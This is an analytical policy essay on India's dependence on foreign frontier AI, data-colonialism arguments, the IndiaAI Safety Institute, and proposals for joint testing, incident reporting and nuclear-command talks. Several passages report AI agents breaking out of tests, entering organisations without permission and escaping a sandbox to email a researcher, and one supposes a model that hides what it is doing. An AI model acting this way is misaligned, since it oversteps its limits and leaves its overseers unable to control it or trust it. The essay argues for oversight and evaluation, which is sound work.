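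Even so, the Nayara case is the closest of these cases to AI. A private supplier stopped a service over the internet, without notice, because of a law India had no part in making. The effect would be worse if the service were an AI agent that scheduled tankers and adjusted the plant, since the staff who used to do that work by hand might have left. In June 2026 the US government did to users of Anthropic's newest models roughly what Microsoft had done to Nayara. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026), published six days later, extends the worry to foreign chips and the software frameworks that developers build on.

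### How long a replacement took

| What India lost | When | Replacement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for Tarapur | About 1980 | French fuel, by 1983 | About 3 years |
| The faster Cray | About 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | About 4 years |
| Rocket-engine designs | 1993 | ISRO's own engine, 2014 | More than 20 years |
| Nayara's email and data | July 2025 | Rediff for email, then Microsoft again | Days |

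When India was denied a technology, it recovered quickly if another company or country sold the same thing, but slowly if its own engineers had to learn to make it. Frontier AI has very few sellers, so India would probably be slow to replace it.

An Indian AI model would also lose value more quickly than a rocket engine. A cryogenic engine from 2014 could still launch a satellite that ISRO had planned in the 1990s, but an Indian model that matched Mythos after 20 years would be useless against attackers who had 20 years of newer models. India's success with rockets is therefore weak evidence that it can catch up in AI by persisting, although it shows that Indian governments will pay for a project for decades once a foreign government has embarrassed them.

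### The theory of data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the best-known academic argument in *Data Colonialism* and the book *The Costs of Connection*, both from 2019. They argue that data colonialism combines the "predatory extractive practices" of historical colonialism with the methods of computing. They say technology companies treat records of daily life as a raw material that belongs to nobody until someone collects it, just as colonial powers treated land and labour as theirs to take.

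Couldry and Mejias compare online terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to the people whose land they were about to seize. The listeners did not know Spanish and had no real way to refuse. The comparison is unfair because nobody is killed for refusing terms of service. It is more persuasive about consent, because few people read the terms and many can't easily do without the service.

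According to this theory, companies extract data from people in Chicago as well as Chennai, and China is a centre of the system along with the United States. The theory is therefore not mainly about rich countries exploiting poor ones. An Indian company that collected Indian data in the same way would be just as much a part of the system.

Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) is closer to the way Indian politicians use the idea. Kwet studied South Africa and argued that American companies dominate it by controlling software, hardware and networks, much as colonial powers once did with railways built to carry goods to the ports. His focus on who owns the infrastructure fits the Nayara case better than a theory about personal data does.

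### The argument in Indian politics and business

Indians were arguing about technology and colonialism before frontier AI became a concern. In February 2016 the telecom regulator banned the kind of pricing behind Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people free access to a few chosen websites. Marc Andreessen, an American investor on Facebook's board, complained on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been an economic catastrophe for India, then apologised after an uproar.

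Mukesh Ambani, who controls the Reliance group, made the most quoted Indian statement of the argument in January 2019. Speaking in front of Modi at a business summit in Gujarat, he recalled Gandhi's campaign against political colonisation and called for "a new movement against data colonisation". He wanted Indians to own and control Indian data. A month later the commerce ministry published a draft e-commerce policy, subtitled "India's Data for India's Development". The draft described the country's data as "a national asset". In June India declined to join a G20 declaration in Osaka favouring the free flow of data across borders.

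Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the taxi company Ola and the AI company Krutrim, later applied the idea to AI. He said foreign AI companies take Indian data and sell back chatbot subscriptions, much as the East India Company shipped out Indian cotton and sold back cloth. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argued that the US cut-off lent weight to Sarvam AI co-founder Vivek Raghavan's warnings of "technological colonisation". It contrasted these with Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani's hope that India would be the world's capital for uses of AI.

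The cotton comparison is weaker than it sounds. Cotton shipped to Manchester left India, but data that a company copies to California can also stay in Bengaluru for an Indian company to use. Colonial governments also controlled trade with taxes, tariffs and soldiers, while an Indian bank can still choose its supplier. The comparison does hold in that the company that turns the raw material into the product earns most of the money and decides who may buy.

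### Who gains from it

The three businessmen all sell an alternative to the foreign products they criticise. Ambani's Jio Platforms, a telecom and internet business, rents GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission. Aggarwal moved Ola from Microsoft's cloud to his own in 2024. Raghavan's company trains its models on subsidised chips. The remedy they propose would bring them money whether or not it protected anyone else, though that doesn't make them wrong.

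Ambani's later conduct shows how flexible the argument can be. In 2020, the year after his speech, Facebook and Google put more than $10 billion into Jio Platforms. An Indian worried about American companies could reasonably ask what had changed apart from the Indian partner. If a rule forced every bank to use one of two approved Indian models, their suppliers could raise prices and cut off customers much as a foreign company could, and the banks would have no alternative.

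The state could also benefit. A government that calls data a national asset can claim a right to use it, and India's data protection law already lets the government exempt its own agencies from it. Moving a citizen's medical records from a server in Virginia to one in Mumbai takes power from an American company without giving any to the citizen. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* warns against copying China or the United States, because China's approach centralises power too much and the American one has let platforms become monopolies.

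A fair version of the colonial argument would answer these objections with measures that protect users against every supplier. India could require companies to let customers export their data and switch models, and could buy from several suppliers. These protections would make a hospital harder to exploit, wherever its supplier was based.

### The debate on slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of other leading AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported him. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) criticised the BRICS leaders for ignoring this call at their summit in New Delhi. He pointed to the agents that had broken out of OpenAI's tests, and to an Anthropic review of 141,006 test runs that found three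 cases of the company's own models getting into real organisations without permission.

Mithun MK wants India to seek a temporary pause that outsiders can verify. Companies would give independent evaluators working inside them access to training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt, and set a date to review the deal. He observes that the Modi government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow down.

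A week later, IT Ministry sources ruled out a pause for India. Asked about agents that act beyond their tasks, they said this counts as a cyber incident and that the ministry was tightening the deadline and content requirements for incident reports, according to Business Standard. So officials had noticed that summer's incidents, but they treated them as a cyber security matter.

Pratyush Kumar, another founder of Sarvam, said of AI that "this is a weapon system now" and concluded that India should accelerate and build its own defences, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He also warned that things could go wrong without regulation. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought that spreading AI and managing its effects was a more immediate concern for India than the existential threat.

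On 29 September Donald Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that Indian industry experts wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and focus on applications rather than a copy of the accord, but disagreed about whether voluntary promises were enough. In November Vaishnaw repeated the government's aim of making India the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

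### Do safety rules keep latecomers down?

Mithun MK supports a pause but worries that it could "freeze the existing hierarchy". Some Americans have a related suspicion, and in September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI faced an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Companies that agree to slow down together may also be agreeing not to compete.

Still, a pause that applied only to the frontier would help India catch up. In a hypothetical case, the leading models score 100 on a capability scale and gain 30 points a year, while India's score 40 and gain 10. After two years without a pause, the leaders would be at 160 and India at 60, a gap of 100 points. If the leaders stopped for those two years, the gap would be 40. India would have cause to complain if the rule still barred it from going past 100 after the others had resumed. A fixed review date would make that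 less likely.

The NPT, by contrast, stopped only newcomers. Indian diplomats could therefore judge any proposed AI rule by whether it limits the country that is ahead. Mandatory inspections of frontier laboratories would pass this test, but the US order of June 2026 would fail because it kept foreigners away from two models while American companies remained free to build better ones. The claim is right about some controls on access but mostly wrong about limits on development.

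### Can India affect the frontier?

The ministry's sources were right that pausing Indian research would do almost nothing for global safety, but that doesn't mean India has no reason to act on frontier risk. Similarly, Bangladesh can't stop other countries from burning coal, but it builds cyclone shelters and argues its case at climate talks.

Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) claims that India could use its legislation to shape AI safety worldwide. That is too optimistic about a law the ministry has not yet published in draft. American companies would probably accept modest Indian rules to keep their Indian customers, but they would be unlikely to redesign a training run to comply, especially if their own government objected.

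India has more control over what a frontier model can do to it than over whether a foreign company loses control of one. It can patch hospital software, separate power-plant controls from the internet and look for unusual outbreaks of disease without any role in a foreign laboratory. The claim that India can do little about these risks is therefore mostly true of loss of control at a foreign company. It does not justify dismissing both risks, because it is mostly false of attacks on India.

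### Does concentrated power cause both dangers?

In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), Nitin Desai, a former UN under-secretary-general, wants a policy that prevents dependence on others and lets India keep some control over AI. Dependence and lack of control both seem to arise because a few companies in two countries build the strongest models and decide how much risk to take and who gets access.

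Concentration causes dependency. If 30 companies in 15 countries sold equally good models, the June order would have been only a nuisance. Concentration has a mixed effect on the risk of catastrophe. It lets a small group of executives take risks with everyone's safety and hide their mistakes. But 30 frontier companies would be much harder to inspect than three, and an agent could escape or a thief could steal a model from any of them.

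Breaking up the power to build models would therefore help with one danger and could worsen the other. Sharing the power to inspect them is safer. Indian inspectors working alongside American ones inside a frontier laboratory could catch dangerous behaviour earlier without needing a copy of the model, and India would have less reason to fear a decision it had no part in. The American government would have to agree, and in September Trump told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a British agency, according to a headline shown beside Business Standard's report *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026).

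### Would sovereign models add to the risk?

Today's Indian models hardly matter for catastrophic risk, and a better speech model built in Bengaluru will not speed up the race among laboratories in California.

The risk would grow if India tried to build the kind of model it most missed in June. Kumar wants a "defence layer", and Sarvam has named cyber security as an area for further work. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help a thief as well as the bank. If Sarvam trained such a model, it would have to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services, which is hard even for much richer companies.

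A rushed programme would be more dangerous than a slow one. Suppose ministers promise an Indian equivalent of Mythos by the next election, and two months before the deadline the team finds that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. A company under less pressure might delay, but this team would have a strong incentive to call the behaviour rare and launch anyway. The claim therefore holds for a national race to the frontier, but not for most of what the IndiaAI Mission now funds.

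Many recent writers on dependency don't want that race:

- Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, says India can succeed without winning the model race if it becomes a country that "cannot be switched off".
- Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, wants India to measure what AI does for people and manage its dependency strategically.
- Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries, but denies that they must therefore depend on the United States or China.
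- Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, asks India to think about what the world needs from it, and not only about applications it can build on other people's infrastructure.

One contributor to the Carnegie India collection in which Singh wrote about the New Delhi summit suggests a practical version of Bhandari's idea. India would find bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, build up work such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan* (Sahdev, 2026) describes a similar bargain from July 2026, in which Japan will let Indian researchers use a government supercomputer and India will help with Japan's shortage of software engineers.

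This kind of leverage adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, which is a major advantage. But it is slow and wouldn't have restored Fable 5 any sooner in June. A reserve of older downloadable models would have been more useful that week.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show what the ranking depends on. The losses are to India, in arbitrary units, and the same amount of Indian effort could go to either danger.

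| | Catastrophe | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% | 20% |
| Loss if it happens | 1,000 | 5 |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the risk that Indian effort removes | 0.1% | 30% |
| Gain from the effort | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The expected harm from catastrophe is ten times that from dependency, but India's effort does 30 times more good when directed against dependency. An official could therefore take catastrophic risk entirely seriously and still spend the money on chips. Effort against catastrophe would do more good only if India could remove more than 3 per cent of the catastrophic risk. If the expected harm is 1 from dependency and 10 from catastrophe, removing 3 per cent of the catastrophic risk prevents 0.3 of harm, the same amount as effort against dependency.

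India may be able to meet that threshold if part of the risk comes from attacks on India. Suppose half of the expected loss of 10 comes from criminals or terrorists who use AI against Indian targets. If faster patching and better disease surveillance removed a tenth of that half, the gain would be 0.5, more than the 0.3 from work on dependency. The original figure of 0.1 per cent is reasonable for an accident in a foreign laboratory, but it looks too low for the security of India's own power grid.

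The threshold also falls if Indian officials count harm to foreigners. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so if a catastrophe hurt every country in proportion to its population, the worldwide loss would be about 5,600. India would then need to remove only about 0.5 per cent of the risk to do as much good as it does by reducing its own dependency. Most governments don't calculate that way, which is one reason countries spend too little on dangers they share.

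The example can also be used to weigh the risk of a sovereign race. If the effort against dependency raised the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent, it would add 0.3 to the expected loss and cancel its whole benefit. An Indian speech model wouldn't raise the risk nearly that much, but an Indian attempt at superintelligence might.

India can also divide its effort between reducing dependency and improving safety. If the gains against dependency rise evenly with effort, moving 1 per cent of the effort to safety gives up 0.003, which is justified if the move removes at least 0.03 per cent of the catastrophic risk. A reduction that large is plausible only if the first safety work is much more productive than the average, as it may be in a country that has barely started. One per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget is about 104 crore rupees, five times what the Mission set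 aside for its safety pillar.

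## Working with Indian institutions on AI safety

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the natural first contact for a foreign government or company that wants to work with India on AI safety. So far the institute seems to award research grants more than it conducts its own research. More of the practical work happens at IIT Madras and CERT-In.

### Does India have a safety institute?

Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. A month earlier, the government had told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it had consulted companies, universities, civil society groups and international organisations about its design. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser described a hub-and-spoke model in which the IndiaAI Mission incubates the institute, and universities and companies join by taking on projects.

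IndiaAI called for partners in May 2025 and extended the deadline to July. Each partner would open a "cell" and do technical work assigned by the institute. The call was for organisations based in India, so a foreign laboratory would probably have to work through one of them. IndiaAI does not seem to have published the names of the partners it chose. There also does not seem to be a public staff list, a separate budget or a result from testing any AI model.

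The safety pillar's visible output is 13 research projects. The Mission picked eight in a first round and five more from over 400 proposals in a second, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Even if the projects received the pillar's whole 20.46 crore rupees, they would average less than 1.6 crore each, or about $190,000.

One of the subjects, machine unlearning, could help against catastrophic misuse. It means removing information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. IIT Jodhpur is working on ways to do this for generative models. The same methods might delete a citizen's medical history or instructions for growing a pathogen, though researchers elsewhere have often recovered the removed material with a little extra training.

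Official and press accounts disagree about whether the institute exists. The Guidelines say it does. So does a government release of July 2026, as summarised in SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a page for civil-service exam candidates. (The page also wrongly gives the entire Mission's budget as the safety pillar's, about 500 times the real figure.) But on 1 October an opinion article in *Hindustan Times* urged India to set up its own institute.

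Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, explained most of the difference six days later. He planned to add projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The government has a name, a mandate and some grants for the institute, which is enough for an official to call it established. But India has not shown that it has the kind of organisation the Hindustan Times article referred to, one that tests models for risk and develops the science of measuring them.

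A foreign institute that wanted to sign an agreement this month would probably have to sign with MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission or a university. This need not prevent an agreement, but it makes it harder to know who will still be responsible for it in three years.

### The work at IIT Madras

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, also heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. One of its projects tracks what members of Parliament ask about AI. In the late 2024 session, they asked about deepfakes, jobs and the planned safety institute, according to CeRAI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*.

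The centre's most useful work for a foreign partner is a design for reporting AI incidents, which Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, published a month before the Guidelines. Suppose a state government's software wrongly stops 3,000 pensions. Under their design:

1. The department has to report the error. A pensioner can report it too, and software that scans the news might find it first.
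2. The report goes into a local database, which a national one can search.
3. Reviewers check the facts, remove names and classify the harm.
4. An independent ombudsman oversees the process and sets deadlines for each stage.
5. The regulator for that sector can fine those responsible or shut the software down.

Raju and Ravindran also want a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use, so that people would know which software made decisions about their pensions.

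Their definition of an incident includes "unforeseen" and "surreptitious" behaviour as well as damage, so it would probably cover the near misses that the Guidelines did not clearly include.

They wanted mandatory reporting for high-risk public systems and a law requiring every AI provider to disclose incidents. The Guidelines relied mainly on voluntary measures. When Ravindran called for mandatory reporting in September 2026, he was returning to an earlier position. The voluntary approach was probably the committee's compromise rather than his own preference.

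One part of the design is out of date. Raju and Ravindran proposed an ombudsman because India had no agency like CERT-In for AI incidents. A year later, CERT-In was issuing warnings about AI models that had exceeded their instructions. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital might have to report it to both CERT-In and the ombudsman, and it would need one form that satisfied both.

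### The international network

India is not in the network that other countries' safety institutes formed in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), the British member. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* predicted that India would run the first such institute in the Global South and become a bridge to richer countries, though Kenya was already in the network.

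The most likely reason for India's absence is that the network formed before India had announced an institute, and India has still not formally established one. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, noted that the members planned to continue their talks at the New Delhi summit, which meant India was due to host a network it did not belong to.

Joining the network may have become easier for India. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Indian government took the word "risk" out of its own summit declaration, so it should be comfortable with the new name.

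The network also runs joint tests. In one led by Singapore, members gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards still worked outside English. One of the languages was Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers, nearly all of them in India, but India's institute did not take part.

### What India has signed and what others have announced

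| Arrangement | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Security Initiative with Britain | July 2024 | Agreed by both governments |
| Network of health regulators on AI | September 2025 | Signed |
| Joint AI centre with Britain | October 2025 | Announced |
| Pax Silica, with an added India–US statement on AI | February 2026 | Signed |
| Access to Mythos for a few Indian organisations | June 2026 | Given, then withdrawn |
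| American assurance against cut-offs | June 2026 | Spoken, by Krishnan's account |
| Anthropic laboratory in India | December 2026 | Announced for early 2027 |

The health agreement is the narrowest of the signed texts and the closest to ordinary safety work. HealthAI (2025) announced that IndiaAI and a digital health institute of the Indian Council of Medical Research had joined a network of regulators who share information on using AI safely in medicine. Through the network, a hospital in Pune, for example, could learn that a scan-reading program had failed abroad.

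According to Joseph's *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Krishnan, Jacob Helberg and the American ambassador signed the February documents. The addition to Pax Silica is called the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. The National e-Governance Division's blog post *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presents the day as a milestone for technology and supply chains, which falls short of an agreement to test models together.

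The Indian and British National Security Advisers coordinate the British initiative, so it reaches the part of the Indian state that MeitY's agreements mostly miss. Their involvement could matter more than the initiative's text.

Company announcements need the most careful reading. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) reported that Anthropic's planned laboratory will focus on uses of AI. The company does also work with CERT-In on cyber defence. "Safety" can mean something quite modest in these deals. Anthropic writes that Pratham, a large education charity, chose it partly for a "shared focus on safety", but the product is a tool for testing pupils, on trial with 1,500 of them in 20 schools.

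None of these arrangements appears to commit anyone to work with India on testing whether frontier models could help people misuse pathogens or could escape human control. At least five forms of cooperation would go further.

### Tests in Indian languages

This would be the easiest to start, and the benefits would reach far beyond India. If a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Maithili than in English, a criminal in Ohio can use translation software to ask in Maithili.

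India would learn how models treat its own citizens, and could build its own AI safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date", Business Standard reported.

The network's ten-language test is a good precedent, and repeating it for India's 22 scheduled languages would take little labour. The test used roughly 600 prompts per language, so 22 languages would need about 13,200. If two speakers each spent three minutes grading every answer, the grading would take 1,320 hours, or about a month for eight people. Six hundred prompts per language are enough to reveal a serious weakness. If a model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests in English and 85 per cent in Maithili, the gap would be nearly six times the standard error, the usual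 measure of chance variation. With 50 prompts in each language, the same gap would be less than twice the standard error.

Finding the graders is harder than paying them. A fluent speaker of Santali may not know whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous, and few chemists read Santali. According to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured also wants Indian tests to cover accents, caste, religion and income. He is right that foreign testers would miss problems in these areas, but a programme that tested only for bias would never detect dangerous chemistry.

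IIT Madras and Singapore's institute could begin by repeating the network's exercise in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. The companies that made the New Delhi commitments have promised better testing in neglected languages, so it would be awkward for them to refuse to cooperate.

### Supervised access for cyber defence

Indian officials have pressed for this more than for anything else on the list. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's main payment network, handled over 21 billion transactions worth more than 27 lakh crore rupees in December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. A flaw in it could stop shops across the country from accepting UPI payments.

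Foreign partners would gain too, because Indian companies write software used in other countries. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that in May Infosys was preparing patches for its banking software, Finacle. Banks in many other countries run Finacle.

Project Glasswing is the precedent, but the American order in June ended the new Indian access within days. Washington can also stop any later scheme at any time. India, for its part, worries about sending secret code abroad.

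Both problems shrink if the work starts with open-source software, the freely published code that Indian banks and power companies use along with everyone else. American engineers could run the model and send CERT-In the flaws they find and the fixes. India wouldn't have to send any secrets abroad, and no foreign national would have access to the model, so an order like June's probably wouldn't apply. India would get less than it wants, but the arrangement could survive the next dispute over export controls.

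### Exchanging incident reports with CERT-In

CERT-In learned of the 2026 intrusions by AI models only because the companies that made the models reported them. With an agreement on what companies report and how fast, India would no longer depend on their goodwill.

A foreign agency would learn about failures it can't see from home. Indian banks, clinics and state governments will use foreign models in ways their developers never tried, and some attacks will reach India first. CERT-In has shared information on ordinary cyber incidents with foreign counterparts for years, under agreements such as the one it signed with the United States in 2017. Business Standard reported that even the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents.

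Companies will hesitate to send CERT-In a report that could lead to a fine or bad publicity. CERT-In's exemption from the Right to Information Act reduces the risk of publicity, because citizens can't easily obtain the reports. But it also means that the Indian public may never hear about a failure that affected it. An agreement could address this by requiring CERT-In to publish a summary, without company names, after the affected organisations have fixed the problem.

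CERT-In and one foreign agency could begin without a treaty by writing a one-page incident form and filling it in for the 2026 incidents, which both sides already know about. If they can't agree on how to describe a past case, they will struggle to describe a new one quickly. A formal agreement would have to pass through diplomats at the Ministry of External Affairs, which Carnegie India lists among the bodies that run India's cyber security.

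### Training evaluators together

Many people in India want to do safety research. More than 400 groups applied for five grants. But few people there have ever tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, as Ravindran and Joshi complained in September.

Evaluators need to know how to contain a model as well as how to program. They often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and Ravindran and Joshi point out that OpenAI's agents were running without safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. A badly run test can therefore cause the accident it was meant to prevent. An Indian team should learn containment before it runs such tests.

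A foreign institute that helped with training would gain colleagues who speak languages its own staff don't, and a second opinion on its methods. People who might run a training course could meet at conferences such as the second International Scientific Exchange on AI safety, which Singapore planned for 2026, according to its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

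Pay is the main difficulty. A good evaluator trained in Chennai can earn several times as much in London or San Francisco, and if a scheme sends ten people abroad for training, only four may come back. It would be safer to bring teachers to India for a few months and train people on open models, which no government can withdraw halfway through the course.

### Talking to Pakistan and China about nuclear command

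The stakes are highest here, and success is least likely. All three countries would gain if none of them let software raise alarms that officers had only minutes to check. India can't get this protection by acting alone, because a mistake by a Pakistani system would endanger Delhi however careful India was.

India and Pakistan have kept up nuclear agreements even when relations between them were very bad. They have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January since 1992, including in the years around the Kargil war. In 2005 they also agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, but that agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

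The obstacles are political. Operation Sindoor left India and Pakistan with very little official contact. China does not accept India as a nuclear-weapon state and has avoided formal nuclear talks with it, partly because talks might look like recognition.

Each government could still declare, without signing a joint agreement, that humans will decide on nuclear use. India has already said as much at the United Nations. Retired officers from the three countries could then meet privately to discuss a harder promise, that no country would move missiles out of storage because of a computer's warning alone. The officers could not commit their governments, but they could find out what wording all three might accept.

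### Do offers of access work better than warnings?

Many people who deal with the Indian government would expect an offer of chips, models or training to succeed where a warning about extinction fails. India's AI safety institute is some evidence for this. In 2024 Carnegie India argued that an institute could help India avoid burdensome regulation and make its rules compatible with foreign markets, and the government announced one within months. By contrast, Waslekar's appeal to the National Security Council about uncontrollable AI has led to no public measure.

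But the institute also shows the drawback of that approach, because the argument used to win support for a project affects what the project becomes. The government was persuaded by the promise of Indian capacity, so it set up a body to build Indian tools. The institute has not yet published a test of a foreign frontier model.

The comparison is also unfair because the warnings seldom came with any offer of help. An official will prefer a visitor who offers a laboratory to one who only warns of danger, for reasons that have little to do with framing. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would offer the same joint testing programme to similar agencies, describing it to some as capacity building and to others as protection against catastrophe.

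Indian officials do respond to danger when somebody can demonstrate it. CERT-In issued its advisory on Mythos 19 days after Anthropic announced the model. Shrivastava cited both Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in when he said in October that AI needed proper regulation and guardrails, Business Standard reported. A few Indians also argue directly from the largest risks. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard column named for the Indian principle of non-violence, argues that India can't be a bystander to superintelligence.

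The claim is about half right. Offering access can get a foreign partner a meeting, but demonstrating a failure probably achieves more than offering access or warning about future harm. The partner would do best to present the offer and the evidence together, for example by showing CERT-In a dangerous answer in Hindi and proposing to look for others. It should also write the safety work into the agreement at the start, because an Indian institution that already has access has less reason to do that work.

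### Does access spread dangerous abilities?

Each organisation with access to a powerful model adds a risk that an employee will misuse it or a thief will steal a password. Suppose each has a 0.5 per cent chance of such a failure in a year. The chance of at least one failure that year would be about 22 per cent across 50 organisations, Glasswing's original size, and about 63 per cent across 200, its size after the June expansion.

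That is a good argument for caution about the whole programme but a weaker one for excluding India. If ten of the 200 were Indian, leaving them out would lower the figure only to 61 per cent, unless Indian organisations were much worse than others at guarding passwords. It would also leave their own systems unrepaired.

When deciding who can use a model, supervision matters more than nationality. A company can monitor use of a model on its own servers and cut off a stolen account, but it can't take back model files once someone has copied them. The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training could use Mythos to find software flaws. In one test, the model escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher, though nobody had told it to. Partners should therefore share fixes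 for such flaws widely, but limit access to the model and never share its files.

The same care applies to the other schemes. A list of Maithili prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or a detailed incident report, can show attackers what to do until the developer fixes the problem.

### Would foreign money deepen dependency?

Google gave CeRAI $1 million when the centre opened in 2023, about two-fifths of what the Indian government set aside for its whole safety pillar over five years. If CeRAI needs another gift, it may hesitate to publish a test that embarrasses Google. The gift doesn't prove that the centre favours Google, however, and Ravindran has called for stricter rules than most technology companies want.

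This problem is worse for CERT-In, because Anthropic helps it defend Indian networks and also makes some of the models that India most needs somebody to examine. If CERT-In comes to rely on Anthropic's engineers, it may be slow to warn the public about Anthropic's AI agents. It would also be in trouble if Washington ordered those engineers to stop helping. Critics of colonial dependency could fairly say that India had handed the job of inspecting foreign technology to the people who sell it.

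It makes more sense to judge foreign help by what remains in India when the partner leaves than to refuse it all, which would leave India with fewer evaluators and the same foreign models. A fellowship that produces a trained tester reduces dependency, as does a set of test questions that an Indian university owns and can run on any company's model, but a dashboard that works only while a foreign company maintains it increases dependency. Several funders are better than one, and none should have a veto over publication.

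India could also fund more of the work itself. The government allocated 782 crore rupees to cyber security in the 2025-26 budget, according to the Press Information Bureau. Two per cent of that, about 15.6 crore, would be nearly four times the safety pillar's yearly average and would cover the month of language grading many times over. With public funding, a company whose model failed could not respond by withdrawing a grant.
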